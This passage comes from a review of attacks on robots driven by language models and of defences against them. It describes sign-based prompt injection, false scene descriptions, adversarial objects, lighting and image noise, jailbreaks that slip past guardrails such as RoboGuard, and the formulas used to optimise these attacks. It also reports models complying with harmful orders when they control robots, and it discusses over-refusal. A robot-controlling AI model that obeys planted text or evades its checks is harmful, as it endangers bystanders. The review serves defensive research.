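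The attack success rate was 75% for Qwen3-VL, 59% for GPT-4o and 56% for Gemini 2.0. The other three models had rates between 21% and 32%, with Claude 3.5 the lowest. Qwen3-VL was also more likely to accept an order in a picture than the same order in its prompt. For simple, unoptimized requests, the rate was 57% for text in the scene and 29% for typed text. Safety training may cover typed requests better than requests written in an image, though the study doesn't test this explanation.

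In these tests, the models had no instruction from a user, so the text on the wall did not have to override one. Li and colleagues also tried text meant to stop a robot from doing an ordinary household task. GPT-4o's rate of successful plans fell from 53% to 13%. That is a relative loss of about 75%, although the paper's table gives the loss as 56.6%. The study did not use a physical robot.

### False facts instead of orders

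A sign can mislead a robot without giving an order. The label in the police-car test gave CloudTrack a false fact, and the system drew the wrong conclusion from it. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied false facts introduced later, in the written scene description that some robots pass to a language model. The attacker leaves the user's instruction unchanged and alters an entry in the description, for example by recording an object in the wrong place. NavGPT, the text-only indoor navigator, depends on such a description.

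They tested the attack in three simulated environments, mostly on tasks that involve handling objects. They measured separately how often the model's plan included the attacker's goal and how often the simulated robot achieved it. Both rates cover only tasks that the system completed when it was not under attack.

| Planning model | Plan adopted the attacker's goal | Robot achieved it |
|---|---|---|
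| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.1% | 45.8% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79.1% | 46.4% |

More than half of the plans that DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed to suit the attacker did not achieve the attacker's goal, for instance because the robot couldn't reach an object or lacked a suitable action. The results for *CHAI* and the environmental jailbreaks therefore call for caution, since most of their scores count only the model's answers. The gap might be smaller in navigation, because less can go wrong in driving forward than in picking up a particular object. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, false facts also worked better than an explicit order in the same place. The order changed 80.5% of plans and achieved the attacker's goal in 34.6% of cases.

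Liu and colleagues then tried the attack on a physical humanoid robot. Its instruction was to walk a set route once and return to the start. The robot sent no pictures to the language model, so the researchers wrote the description of the room by hand and included the false entry. Given this description, the robot left the route partway and walked towards a computer. The trial shows that a false description can change where a physical robot walks, but not that anything in the room could have produced one. Liu and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and give no success rate.

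An attacker would still need a way to corrupt the description. The study assumes that manipulated perception or a damaged map could do this, but doesn't show how. In *CHAI*, a sign caused the vision model to mislabel a car, which suggests one possible way. But none of these studies follows a single attack from a sign, through a false description, to a robot's movement.

### Objects that divert a navigator

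Some attacks through the camera need no readable text. In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) change the appearance of a three-dimensional object so that a navigator behaves differently after seeing it. The attack is white-box and, according to Li and Jiang, uses a differentiable renderer, software that computes how each change to the object's surface would change the picture.

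The object can make a navigator stop early or follow a route of several steps that the attacker chose. It also works for instructions and routes that Yang and colleagues did not use when they designed it. This gives the attacker more control than Wen and colleagues demonstrated with their text suffix. However, the attacker needs the model's weights, and a physical copy of the object would have to reproduce the computed colours accurately enough to have the same effect through a real camera.

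An attacker without access to the model's weights can also cause failures by changing surfaces. As a comparison for his lighting attack, Li altered the wall textures in a simulator by trial and error. Two navigation models then failed in 38% to 88% of the episodes they had completed without an attack. Li fitted the textures to each episode and aimed only to make the robot fail, which is easier than sending it to a chosen place.

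### Changing the light

Li's attack, which appeared at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, changes the lighting but not the objects in the room. It assumes that the attacker controls one light for the whole simulated home and can run the navigator repeatedly while recording its position and heading. The targets, SPOC and FLaRe, are two models trained for household tasks in AI2-THOR, not general-purpose language models.

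In the steady version, the attack looks for a bad brightness and keeps it for the whole episode. It runs the navigator under slightly brighter and slightly darker light, and scores each run by

*J* = Σ_*t* (*t*/*T*) · ‖*pos*(*s_t*) − *G*‖

where *pos*(*s_t*) is the robot's position at step *t*, *G* is the goal and *T* is the number of steps. The search usually moves towards whichever light gives the higher score. The factor *t*/*T* gives more weight to late errors, because a robot has less time to correct them. Being 4 metres from the goal adds 1 to the score a quarter of the way through the run and 4 at the end.

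The switching version also turns the light on and off during the run. At each step, it compares the robot's next move with the light on and off, and switches the light if that would turn the robot further from its goal.

The table gives the attributable failure rate for each kind of lighting, which is the share of episodes completed in the clean run that failed under that lighting.

| Model and task | Random brightness | Searched brightness | Searched brightness and switching |
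|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find an object | 23.2% | 60.4% | 96.2% |
| SPOC, fetch an object | 75.0% | 100% | 100% |
| SPOC, visit every room | 23.8% | 52.4% | 70.7% |
| FLaRe, find an object | 12.2% | 47.3% | 52.7% |
| FLaRe, fetch an object | 17.3% | 68.8% | 93.6% |
| FLaRe, visit every room | 15.1% | 57.5% | 74.8% |

All the failure rates that Li reports for SPOC's fetching task are multiples of 12.5%, so the 100% figure may be based on as few as eight successful clean episodes.

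The highest failure rates also depend on unlimited switching. When SPOC searched for an object, a single switch of the light raised the failure rate only from 60.4% to 63.2%, and three raised it to 65.1%. When the light switched as often as in the full attack but at random moments, the rate was 85.9%. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from constant flicker, with the timing adding about ten percentage points. People in the room would notice such flicker, although a faulty lamp could produce something similar without an attacker.

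The search has an advantage over the random baseline because it tries several brightness levels and stops as soon as one makes the robot fail. Some episodes might also have failed if Li had repeated them in normal light, but the study includes no such repeats. The random-brightness column is therefore the best available guide to how an unplanned change in lighting affects the robot.

An attacker in a physical building also could not return the robot to the start to try another brightness, or see its next move under both settings before choosing one. The attacker would therefore need an accurate simulation of the building and the robot. Many cameras adjust their exposure automatically, which might cancel out a steady change in brightness but would be less effective against a sudden one.

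### Noise on the camera image

*AdvNav* tests a navigator that uses a general-purpose model. Li and Jiang ran it in the Matterport3D simulator and added the same cloudy pattern to every camera frame of a run. This attack changes the images but nothing in the surroundings. An attacker would need access to the image stream, or could perhaps reach the robot and put a film over its lens.

The attack searches for a pattern separately for each instruction, using up to 20 rounds with ten candidates each. It scores candidates partly by how far the agent ends up from the goal and how much its route deteriorates. Since many patterns leave the route unchanged, a second score measures how close the agent came to a mistake:

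*R* = Σ_*t* (*z_t^sec* − *z_t^opt*)

Here *z_t^opt* is the probability of the correct action at step *t*, and *z_t^sec* is the probability of the most likely wrong action. If these are 0.60 and 0.30, the step contributes −0.30. If noise changes them to 0.50 and 0.45, the agent still makes the right move, but the step now contributes −0.05, and the search continues in that direction.

Li and Jiang's attack uses the probability that the model gives each action, although they call it black-box. In a smaller test, it caused 47.9% of previously successful runs to fail, compared with 30.9% without the action probabilities and 23.4% for an unguided random search. A navigator that reveals only its chosen move would be harder to attack this way, but not immune.

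Li and Jiang attacked HAMT, a smaller model trained for navigation, and MapGPT, which *BadNAVer* also used, here running on Qwen3-VL or GPT-4V. The table shows the share of successful clean runs that failed under four kinds of disturbance. They tuned each kind of disturbance with the same number of attempts.

| Disturbance | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in brightness | 7.7% | 48.6% | 55.3% |
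| Black patch over part of the image | 38.7% | 17.8% | 27.4% |
| Random grain | 19.1% | 58.8% | 76.9% |
| AdvNav's cloudy pattern | 49.7% | 66.0% | 87.3% |

With GPT-4V, ordinary image grain did nearly as much damage as the evolved pattern. Much of the 87.3% therefore reflects a navigator that performs poorly on degraded images in general, a weakness that sensor faults can also expose. The navigator was not very capable even without the attack. Its success weighted by path length (SPL) was 39.9%, and it fell to 4.7% during the attack. Li and Jiang tested MapGPT on only 165 instructions, and the 87.3% probably corresponds to 55 failures among 63 successful clean runs.

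Some of these failures could be due to chance, since a language model may choose differently when it repeats a route, and the search gives it many opportunities to fail. As a rough check, the black patch had the same number of attempts but caused only 17.8% and 27.4% of MapGPT's successful runs to fail, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain the much higher rates for grain and the cloudy pattern.

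Li's lighting attack used no general-purpose language model. Navigators that do use one might also be vulnerable to changes in room light, since MapGPT was far more sensitive to brightness than HAMT. But the disturbance in *AdvNav* shifts all pixels equally, while a real lamp also creates shadows and reflections.

### Changes of viewpoint, light and distance

The evidence that an attack works from new viewpoints is strongest for signs. When Burbano and colleagues designed a sign for a single landing image, it succeeded in 84.4% of cases on that image but 48.4% on new ones. A sign designed for several images reached 72.8% on those and 71.4% on new ones. The object by Yang and colleagues also worked on new routes in simulation. By contrast, Li's method searches for a brightness separately for each episode, and *AdvNav* fits its pattern to each instruction. Neither study shows that a brightness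 or pattern found for one route works on another, so an attacker might have to repeat the search for every journey.

There is less evidence on light. The physical photographs in *CHAI* include good and poor lighting, but the results combine them. Burbano and colleagues also added artificial rain to their simulated images. With GPT-4o, the landing attack's success rate stayed at about 72%, while the tracking attack's fell from 91% to 80%. With InternVL, both rates rose by about ten points. Rain may make InternVL more error-prone in general, since it probably doesn't make a sign more persuasive. Checking this would require results for rainy images without a sign, which the paper doesn't include.

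There is least evidence on the effect of distance, although distance determines whether a camera can read a sign at all. Burbano and colleagues varied the drone's distance in simulated images and moved the obstacle car between photographs, but they don't report success by distance. Li and colleagues found success rates of 74% to 75% whether the text was on a wall, a table, the floor or the camera lens. These results are weak evidence about distance, because they pasted the text onto finished pictures and text-recognition software could read it in 91% of them, whereas a notice across a dark corridor might cover only a few pixels.

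None of these studies had a physical robot steer by its own camera past a misleading sign, an optimized object or a manipulated light. The closest results are *CHAI*'s photographs from a real vehicle and the humanoid that walked off its route after researchers typed in a false description. Neither includes the blur of a moving camera or the changing view of a sign as the robot approaches. They also don't show whether a navigator that follows a false sign would return to its original instruction after passing it.

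## Defences and the control layers below the model

If someone tampers with the instruction to a hotel's delivery robot, the model may send the robot to the wrong room. The model's command still has to pass through other software before the wheels turn. A plan checker may compare it with a list of rules, a local planner turns it into a path around nearby obstacles, and a collision monitor can halt the robot. A person may also be able to press an emergency stop. Each layer catches only some errors, and a defence that stops a known attack may fail once the attacker adapts.

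### Extra wording in the prompt

The easiest defence is to add text that directs the model back to its task. Wen and colleagues tried this against their own suffix attack. Their method rewrites the prompt to emphasize the words that matter for navigation, and tells the model to reason step by step, plan first, or play a role. The table shows the share of tasks the navigators completed.

| Navigator and routes | Clean | Suffix, no defence | Step by step | Plan first | Role-play |
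|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Touchdown | 6.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| VELMA-FT, Touchdown | 21.2% | 8.0% | 10.4% | 9.1% | 12.9% |
| VELMA-RBL, Touchdown | 24.5% | 3.9% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 12.8% |
| VELMA-FT, Map2seq | 38.5% | 3.8% | 6.3% | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| VELMA-RBL, Map2seq | 42.5% | 11.4% | 17.1% | 16.5% | 29.0% |

Role-play worked best, but it restored only 37% to 57% of the performance that the two fine-tuned navigators had lost to the suffix. In Wen and colleagues' table, VELMA-FT's score improved by 463% on Map2seq, from 3.8% to 21.4%, and by 61% on Touchdown, but their text gives the 463% figure for both sets of routes.

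The team did not report runs with the new prompts and no attack. Step-by-step reasoning and role-play are general methods for improving a language model's answers, so the navigators might have improved in those runs too. The team also did not adapt the attack to the new prompts. It reused the suffix it had computed on LLaMA instead of searching for one that works against the new wording.

Liu and colleagues tested a self-reminder, a phrase before each instruction that repeats the navigator's original goal, against *PINA*, their optimized injection. It lowered the attack success rate on NavGPT from 75.0% to 68.8%. Success weighted by path length rose from 3.56% to 5.49%, still far below the 14.3% in runs without an attack. The success rates in their main comparison on this navigator are all consistent with a sample of 16 runs. If that was the sample size here, the reminder prevented one successful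 attack. They call the test an "adaptive defense", but they don't describe optimizing the injected text again with the reminder in place.

*A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested secure prompting on a simulated robot. This defence adds a standing security instruction to the prompt, meant to help the model detect malicious input. The reported overall improvement of 30.8% is the average of a 37.1% improvement in detecting attacks and a 24.4% improvement in task performance, so it is not the share of attacks that the defence stopped. The model still missed many attacks, and its response time rose by 23.9%.

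The group extended this work in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2025). The newer system also gives the model a record of its last commands and their results, and checks its commands against LiDAR readings. The team reports improvements of up to 325% in complex environments under attack, and describes a deployment on a physical robot. The relative figure is hard to interpret without the starting score, since a rise from 4% to 17% is also a 325% improvement.

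All these defences put protective wording in the same input as the attacker's text, and nothing forces the model to follow the protective wording and ignore the attacker's text.

### Refusal by the model

A model may refuse a harmful request without any added defence, but it does so much less often when it controls a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), models responding in text refused 73% of requests from a user and 84% when the text was about a robot. They refused about 19% when they controlled a simulated robot arm.

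The result held on a physical arm. Six of the models refused 72% of the requests in text but 18% in 612 physical trials. Two of them, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 76% and 100% of the text requests but none in their 201 physical trials. The models received the same list of objects in both settings, so missing information does not explain the difference.

The exact rates for a robot arm may not carry over to navigation, but they agree with *BadNAVer*, where models rarely refused harmful orders in plain words. Refusal also doesn't help against ordinary mistakes. If the model picks the wrong room, the trip still looks harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse.

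### Signs that help and signs that mislead

Anyone who can print a sign can redirect a robot that obeys all written text, but a robot that ignores all text will miss genuine warnings, such as a notice that the floor is wet. Chang, Xue and colleagues call this problem trust boundary confusion in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (April 2026). Their study tests both kinds of error together, whereas most attack studies count only how often a model follows a misleading sign.

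Seven models each received a user's instruction and a picture with added text. Some texts were helpful, such as a notice that an appliance was out of order, and others were meant to change the task. The main evaluation used 250 image-editing cases and 100 household tasks for a robot. Software compared each model's plan with one plan that fit the user's request and another that fit the added text. If the model's plan was closer to the second, the software counted the model as having followed the text.

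The defence splits the work into three model calls. An observation step lists every sign, label and symbol in the picture without acting on any of them. A judgement step receives this list with the user's instruction and classifies the text as either a legitimate constraint or an attempt to take over the task. The planning step then follows either the text or the user. The table shows how often five of the models followed misleading text (first number, lower is better) and helpful text (second number, higher is better).

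| Model | No defence | Observation only | Judgement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% / 65.0% | 2.4% / 70.7% | 1.8% / 97.0% | 0.7% / 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% / 3.7% | 3.5% / 21.3% | 2.9% / 66.0% | 0.0% / 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% / 45.3% | 36.0% / 52.0% | 0.4% / 0.1% | 0.7% / 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% / 9.3% | 29.1% / 28.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.3% / 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.0% / 3.0% | 4.0% / 1.7% | 2.0% / 1.7% | 0.0% / 38.0% |

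Without a defence, GPT-5 never followed misleading text, so a test that only counted attacks would rank it among the most secure models. But it also ignored over 96% of the helpful texts, although it could read them. Transcribing signs without judging them made Gemini and Claude much easier to mislead, presumably because the attacker's words then reached the planner as ordinary text. In tests with GPT-4o, a simple filter that removed all embedded instructions blocked every misleading text and every helpful one.

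Chang and colleagues report that, across robot and image-editing tasks, models with the full defence followed misleading text in 2.46% of cases on average, and most models followed over 95% of the helpful texts. These combined results are impressive, but they appear to come from the image-editing tests, in which a helpful text is a copyright notice or a request not to alter the picture. The figures for robots are less detailed.

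The physical evidence consists of two cases with a small robot arm. In one, a user asked the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, and a handwritten note warned that the paint was still wet. GPT-4o ignored the note and planned to move the toy, while the defended system raised an alert. In the other, a nearby artwork contained words that made GPT-4o refuse a legitimate request. The defended system treated the words as irrelevant and completed the task. Chang and colleagues also describe cases with edited street photographs and a drone's choice of a landing roof, where a false sign misled Qwen but not the defended system. These examples show that the method can work with a real camera, but they are too few to support the claim that it transfers "reliably" to physical deployments, and none involves a robot driving through a building.

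Making three calls also slows each decision. Zhou and colleagues measured 2.6 seconds per call for Claude Opus 5.5, so a robot would wait almost eight seconds per decision unless it ran the extra steps only when it detected new text.

Chang and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to deceive both the observation and the judgement step, which should be harder than deceiving one model. They did not test an attack designed to deceive both steps. In their tests, image noise computed using the model's weights made an undefended Qwen model follow the attacker in 94% of cases, and the three-step defence reduced this only to 56%. Ordinary JPEG compression, which destroys fine detail in an image, reduced it to under 4%.

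The judgement step relies on a sign's wording, not its source, so it cannot distinguish a forged "closed" notice from a genuine one with the same text. If the system accepts the forgery as legitimate, it sets the user's instruction aside. Developers could limit the damage by letting signs forbid actions but never authorize them. A false assurance that a roof is safe would then have no effect. An attacker could still put a prohibition on the safe roof and leave the crowded one as the only option.

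### Checking the plan before the robot moves

A plan checker examines the model's decision and can block a bad one without determining whether an attack or an ordinary mistake caused it.

*Physical Agentic AI* (2026) describes a language model that coordinates a drone and a ground robot in a simulator. With no safeguards, 53% of the commands that reached the robots should have been blocked. Putting the rules in the model's prompt reduced this to 23%, and adding software that blocked faulty steps reduced it to zero. The software also stopped all eight faults that the researchers had planted, with no false blocks, but these were planning errors, not attacks.

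Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, designed a checker called RoboGuard for use against attackers. It works as follows:

1. The developer writes general rules in advance. The tests used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. As the robot moves, its software builds a map of named regions, the paths between them and the objects in each.
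3. A second language model receives the rules and the map and turns them into specific constraints, such as not driving to a region where a person is standing. It never receives the user's instruction, so text in the instruction can't mislead it directly.
4. The software translates the proposed plan and the constraints into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never" and "not until", and checks the plan step by step.
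5. If the plan satisfies the constraints, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with one that does.

The full constraint is

φ_safe = φ⁽¹⁾ ∧ φ⁽²⁾ ∧ … ∧ φ⁽ⁿ⁾

where each φ⁽ⁱ⁾ comes from one rule and ∧ means "and", so a plan has to satisfy all of them. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the robot always receives a plan that does. The proof covers the comparison but not the constraints themselves. If the second model overlooks that a hammer can serve as a weapon, a plan to fetch the hammer for an attacker will pass.

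The tests covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching someone and driving into a person. Most attacks used RoboPAIR, the automated search for jailbreak prompts. Each figure comes from 210 trials on simulated maps.

| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a fixed jailbreak text | 82.3% | 0.9% |
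| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapted using RoboGuard's inputs and outputs | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, adapted with access to RoboGuard's internal state and the map | – | 5.2% |

Of these defences, this one faced the strongest test against an adaptive attacker, and the attack success rate stayed low even when the attacker could see everything. But each adapted attack used only 15 model queries, and the attacker could read the map but not change it. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would make RoboGuard fail. Planting false scene descriptions, as Liu, Wang and colleagues did, would be one way to corrupt it, because the checker would have no basis for forbidding the route if the map showed no person.

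RoboGuard also ran on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled outdoor robot with a depth camera and LiDAR. It blocked all 35 RoboPAIR prompts, every one of which had succeeded without it. In one run, the planner was directing the robot to find a person and hit them. RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore while the map was empty, then added a constraint that prevented the approach once the robot had detected someone. The physical trials did not include attacks adapted to the defence.

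An attacker who adapts to a defence can weaken it. Nagaraja and colleagues found in simulation that giving each robot in a team its own model call reduced the spread of an injection between robots. They then wrote a prompt tailored to this design, and it spread through the robots' shared memory.

An independent test of RoboGuard was much less favourable. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails on simulated household tasks, using GPT-4o as the planner and five kinds of jailbreak. RoboGuard failed to intervene in 82% of the attacked runs. The simulated harm occurred in 23.9% of attacked runs with RoboGuard and 47.7% without a guardrail. RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of runs, so its interventions cannot account for all of this 23.8-percentage-point drop.

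Much of the difference from the original results probably comes from the tasks. The household test involves fires, electric shocks and poisoning, while RoboGuard's developers tested mainly where a mobile robot goes and what it does near people. Developers therefore can't rely on a plan checker's published success rate when they install it in a new setting. The benchmark's attackers also refined their prompts against the planner, not the guardrail.

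Adding a camera image did not help the text-based checkers either. EMBGuard, a classifier trained to detect physical hazards, missed 33% of attacked runs when given only the instruction and 64% when also given the camera image. Wang and colleagues suggest that the image dilutes the warning signs in the text.

### False refusals and delay

RoboGuard let the Jackal complete all ten safe tasks, but ten tasks are too few to show that it rarely blocks safe ones. If it wrongly blocked one safe task in ten on average, it would still allow all ten about a third of the time.

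Caution reduced planning accuracy more in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026), which proposes a system that can carry out a navigation instruction, ask for clarification or reject it. The system planned correctly for 42.6% of feasible multi-step instructions, compared with 80.3% for the best ordinary planner. On single-step instructions, it reached 91.2%, compared with 100% for the best alternative. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to the system's conservative design.

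How cautious a checker should be depends on what its errors cost. Let *p* be the probability that a plan is harmful, *H* the cost of carrying out a harmful plan, and *R* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is the better choice when

*p* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *R*, or *p* > *R* / (*H* + *R*)

If a false refusal carries a penalty of 1 and hitting a person a penalty of 1,000, the robot should refuse when the probability of hitting someone exceeds about 0.1%. If the worst outcome is a trip to the wrong room, with a penalty of 3, it should refuse only when the probability of that mistake exceeds 25%. A single threshold for both cases would be far too strict or far too lax for one of them. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) points out that three existing robot systems that choose between acting, asking and refusing do not link their thresholds to such penalties. It also cites a user study in which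 people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused.

Checking also takes time. In the drone and ground robot simulation, planning took 3.0 seconds with the enforced checks and 1.4 seconds without safeguards. RoboGuard needs one extra model query and about 4,300 tokens per check. In the household benchmark, runs took about 15 times as long with RoboGuard as without a guardrail. A robot can wait for a checker to review a whole route, but it can't wait when it has to decide whether to brake.

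### What low-level control can and cannot prevent

After the plan check, a local planner turns the chosen destination into a path. It can reject a point inside a wall or behind a closed door, but it does not correct a wrong destination that the robot can reach.

Collision avoidance works on a shorter scale. Zhang, Kong and colleagues check every forward command against the LiDAR readings:

*l*(θ) − |*d*| ≥ *dist*, for every angle θ between −*r* and *r*

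Here *l*(θ) is the measured distance to the nearest obstacle at angle θ, *d* is the distance the model orders the robot to move, *r* sets the width of the sector that the rule covers, and *dist* is the clearance that must remain. If the model orders a move of 500 millimetres and a chair leg is 700 millimetres ahead, 200 millimetres would remain. If the required clearance is 300 millimetres, the software rejects the command, whether the model misjudged the distance or an attacker wrote the command.

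The rule applies only before a move, so protecting someone who steps in front of a moving robot requires a monitor that keeps checking. Zhang and colleagues treat turning and stopping as inherently safe and do not check them. But the robot dog in tests by Zhou and colleagues wedged itself in a door frame by turning too early, and a robot that stops in front of an emergency exit can do harm by blocking it.

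A LiDAR-based controller is still worth having. In the Tongji evaluation, the navigator with LiDAR collided in 7% of runs and the one without in 51%, although the two also differed in other ways. A downward-facing sensor could detect the low steps that the LiDAR missed, but a more capable language model would not change the LiDAR's field of view.

Braking also takes space. A robot that travels at speed *v*, reacts after time *t* and then slows down at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

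*v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

A robot moving at 1 metre per second that takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared travels 0.7 metres before it stops. If a person has to notice the danger and press a button, which might take 1.5 seconds, the robot travels 2 metres. An automatic stop on the robot therefore prevents many impacts that a human supervisor could not.

None of this prevents the model from sending the robot to the wrong destination. To address that, a developer can mark keep-out zones on the robot's map and have the controller block entry to them, whatever command the model sends. The table compares the layers for several outcomes, based on how each layer works rather than on an experiment.

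| Outcome | Plan check | Keep-out zone | LiDAR stop | Emergency stop by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hits a wall | Rarely prevents it, since plans seldom include exact movements | No | Yes, if the laser detects the wall in time | Only if the person is quick enough |
| Robot falls down a staircase | Only if the map shows the stairs | Yes, if marked | Often not, since the drop is below the laser's plane | Only if the person is quick enough |
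| Robot enters a forbidden room | Yes, if a rule covers the room | Yes, if the robot's estimate of its position is right | No | Yes, if someone notices |
| Robot goes to the wrong permitted room | Only if it knows the right one | No | No | Only if someone knows the right one |
| Robot blocks an emergency exit | Yes, if a rule and the map cover it | Yes, if marked | No | No, the robot stays where it is |

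These limits also need protection. An attacker with full control of the robot's computer could switch off a keep-out zone or collision check that runs on it. The Bluetooth flaw in several Unitree robots allowed that level of control. A stop circuit that cuts power to the motors without going through the computer would still work.

An emergency stop also has to suit the machine. A wheeled robot usually comes to rest safely when its motors lose power, but a legged robot may collapse onto someone beside it, and a drone falls. A drone therefore needs a controlled landing, which depends on its sensors and on software that can find a clear place to land.

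## What an attack success rate shows and how many runs it needs

Most studies of attacks and defences report their main result as an attack success rate (ASR). Their definitions of success vary so much that an attack with a higher rate in one study is not necessarily more dangerous than an attack with a lower rate in another. Many rates also include failures that would have happened without the attack, and some come from so few runs that chance could explain much of the result.

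### What counts as a successful attack

| Study and test | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, NavGPT with GPT-3.5 | The mission fails, judged by a fall in path-weighted success | 75% |
| *BadNAVer*, GPT-4o with camouflaged requests | The navigator goes along with a harmful request, apparently judged by its written reasoning | 97% |
| Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o with photographs from a research car | The model answers "proceed" to a single picture | 88% |
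| Burbano and colleagues, simulated drone | The drone lands on the wrong roof | 92% |

Ranking these four percentages would be meaningless because they use different definitions of success. If a robot never moved, the attack success rate would be 100% under the first definition, because the robot would fail every mission, and 0% under the last, because it would never land on the wrong roof. Even a single attack can have very different rates under two definitions. The false scene descriptions that Liu, Wang and colleagues planted changed almost all of one model's plans but achieved the attacker's goal in fewer than half of the tasks.

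Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of probability and both measurements are sound. One of their examples is a study of chatbot jailbreaks that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The newer method sampled 392 answers to each harmful prompt and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while the older one got a single answer. If each answer has a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *K* attempts is

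1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.01 of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *K* = 392 independent attempts succeeds is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered harmful prompts to a small LLaMA 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on the same model, though a different system judged those answers.

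The same effect can inflate the results of attacks on robots. *AdvNav*, for example, tries up to 200 noise patterns for each instruction. Even without an attack, a navigator that fails one run in ten on a route has an 88% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs. For a fair comparison, the robot needs as many attempts without the attack as the attacker had with it.

Errors by the judge can also make two equally secure systems look different. If α is the true success probability, the expected rate is

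E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge detects and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both of two systems, and the judge is right in 80% of cases on each. But it makes different kinds of errors on the two, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

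Human raters can detect an automatic judge's errors if they check enough cases. In *BadNAVer*, the automatic success rate for jailbreaks on GPT-4o was 56.5%, while human raters counted eight successes in ten samples. With only ten samples, the gap could be chance, so it doesn't show whether the automatic judge was missing successes.

People also judge the same run differently when the definition of success is vague. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink and then tipped the cup over on the table. Two of them considered the run a failure and the third considered it a success. They recommend writing a detailed definition before testing and having someone else apply it, because that person is more likely to notice ambiguities. An attack study needs the same precision, since observers could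 easily disagree about whether a robot "approached" a person.

### Failures that would have happened anyway

In an invented example, a robot attempts 100 tasks and completes 22 of them in clean runs. Under attack, it completes only five of those 22 and none of the others. It therefore fails 95% of its tasks under attack, but it already failed 78% when nobody interfered. The attributable failure rate leaves out the tasks that it could not complete in the first place:

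(tasks completed in the clean run that fail under attack) / (tasks completed in the clean run) = 17/22 ≈ 77%

The overall success rate fell by 17 percentage points, so the robot's owner can expect about 17 more failures per 100 tasks under this attack. The 77% is the share of the robot's successes that the attack removed. A study should report both figures, because a 77% drop means losing about 17 successes if the robot had 22 and about 69 if it had 90.

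The word "attributable" is only justified if the robot would have completed the same tasks again without the attack. If every task had a 22% chance of success on each attempt, 78% of the tasks completed in the first clean run would fail in a second one, with no attacker involved. If the robot could always complete the same 22 tasks and never any others, none would fail. In general, the share that chance alone would cause to fail is

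1 − (Σ *p_i*²) / (Σ *p_i*)

where *p_i* is the chance of completing task *i* in a clean run. A single clean run per task can't show where between these extremes a robot lies.

In the example, the robot completed only five tasks under attack, which suggests that the attack had an effect. With chance alone, about 17 of the earlier failures would also have become successes, and the total would have stayed near 22. A study that attacks only the tasks completed in the clean run can't make this comparison.

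Repeating the clean runs is a more direct test. If the robot completes 18 of its 22 tasks in a second clean run, ordinary variation accounts for a failure rate of 4/22, or 18%. The attack then adds about 59 percentage points to the failure rate, rather than 77. This comparison is fair because the tasks are selected using only the first clean run.

Physical robots need such repeats because researchers can't fully control their surroundings. In the Tongji evaluation, Wang and colleagues ran each task once per system with a fixed random seed. The seed fixes random choices in the software but not the daylight or the grip of the wheels, so the results don't show how often the same robot would repeat its successes.

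Conditions can also change between sessions. In tests by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a robot arm folded a shirt successfully in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. After someone reorganized the laboratory, the arm failed all eight runs from the same arrangements. If those eight had been the attacked runs of a security study, the attack would have appeared to work every time. Mixing clean and attacked runs within a session reduces this risk.

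### The 75% success rate in PINA

The 75% attack success rate that Liu and colleagues report for NavGPT with GPT-3.5 is hard to interpret because the average navigation error rose just from 8.49 to 8.76, and success weighted by path length (SPL) was only 14.3% before the attack.

The paper doesn't report the navigator's plain success rate, which can't be lower than its SPL and may be somewhat higher. If it was 20%, the attack could have turned at most 20 tasks in 100 from successes into failures. The 75% attack success rate would then either include tasks that the navigator failed even without the attack or cover only those it had completed, and the paper doesn't specify which. SPL fell from 14.3% to 3.56%, a relative loss of 75%, which would fit the second reading. But the best of the simpler injections had an attack success rate of 50% and reduced SPL by only 30%, so it's unclear which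 reading is right.

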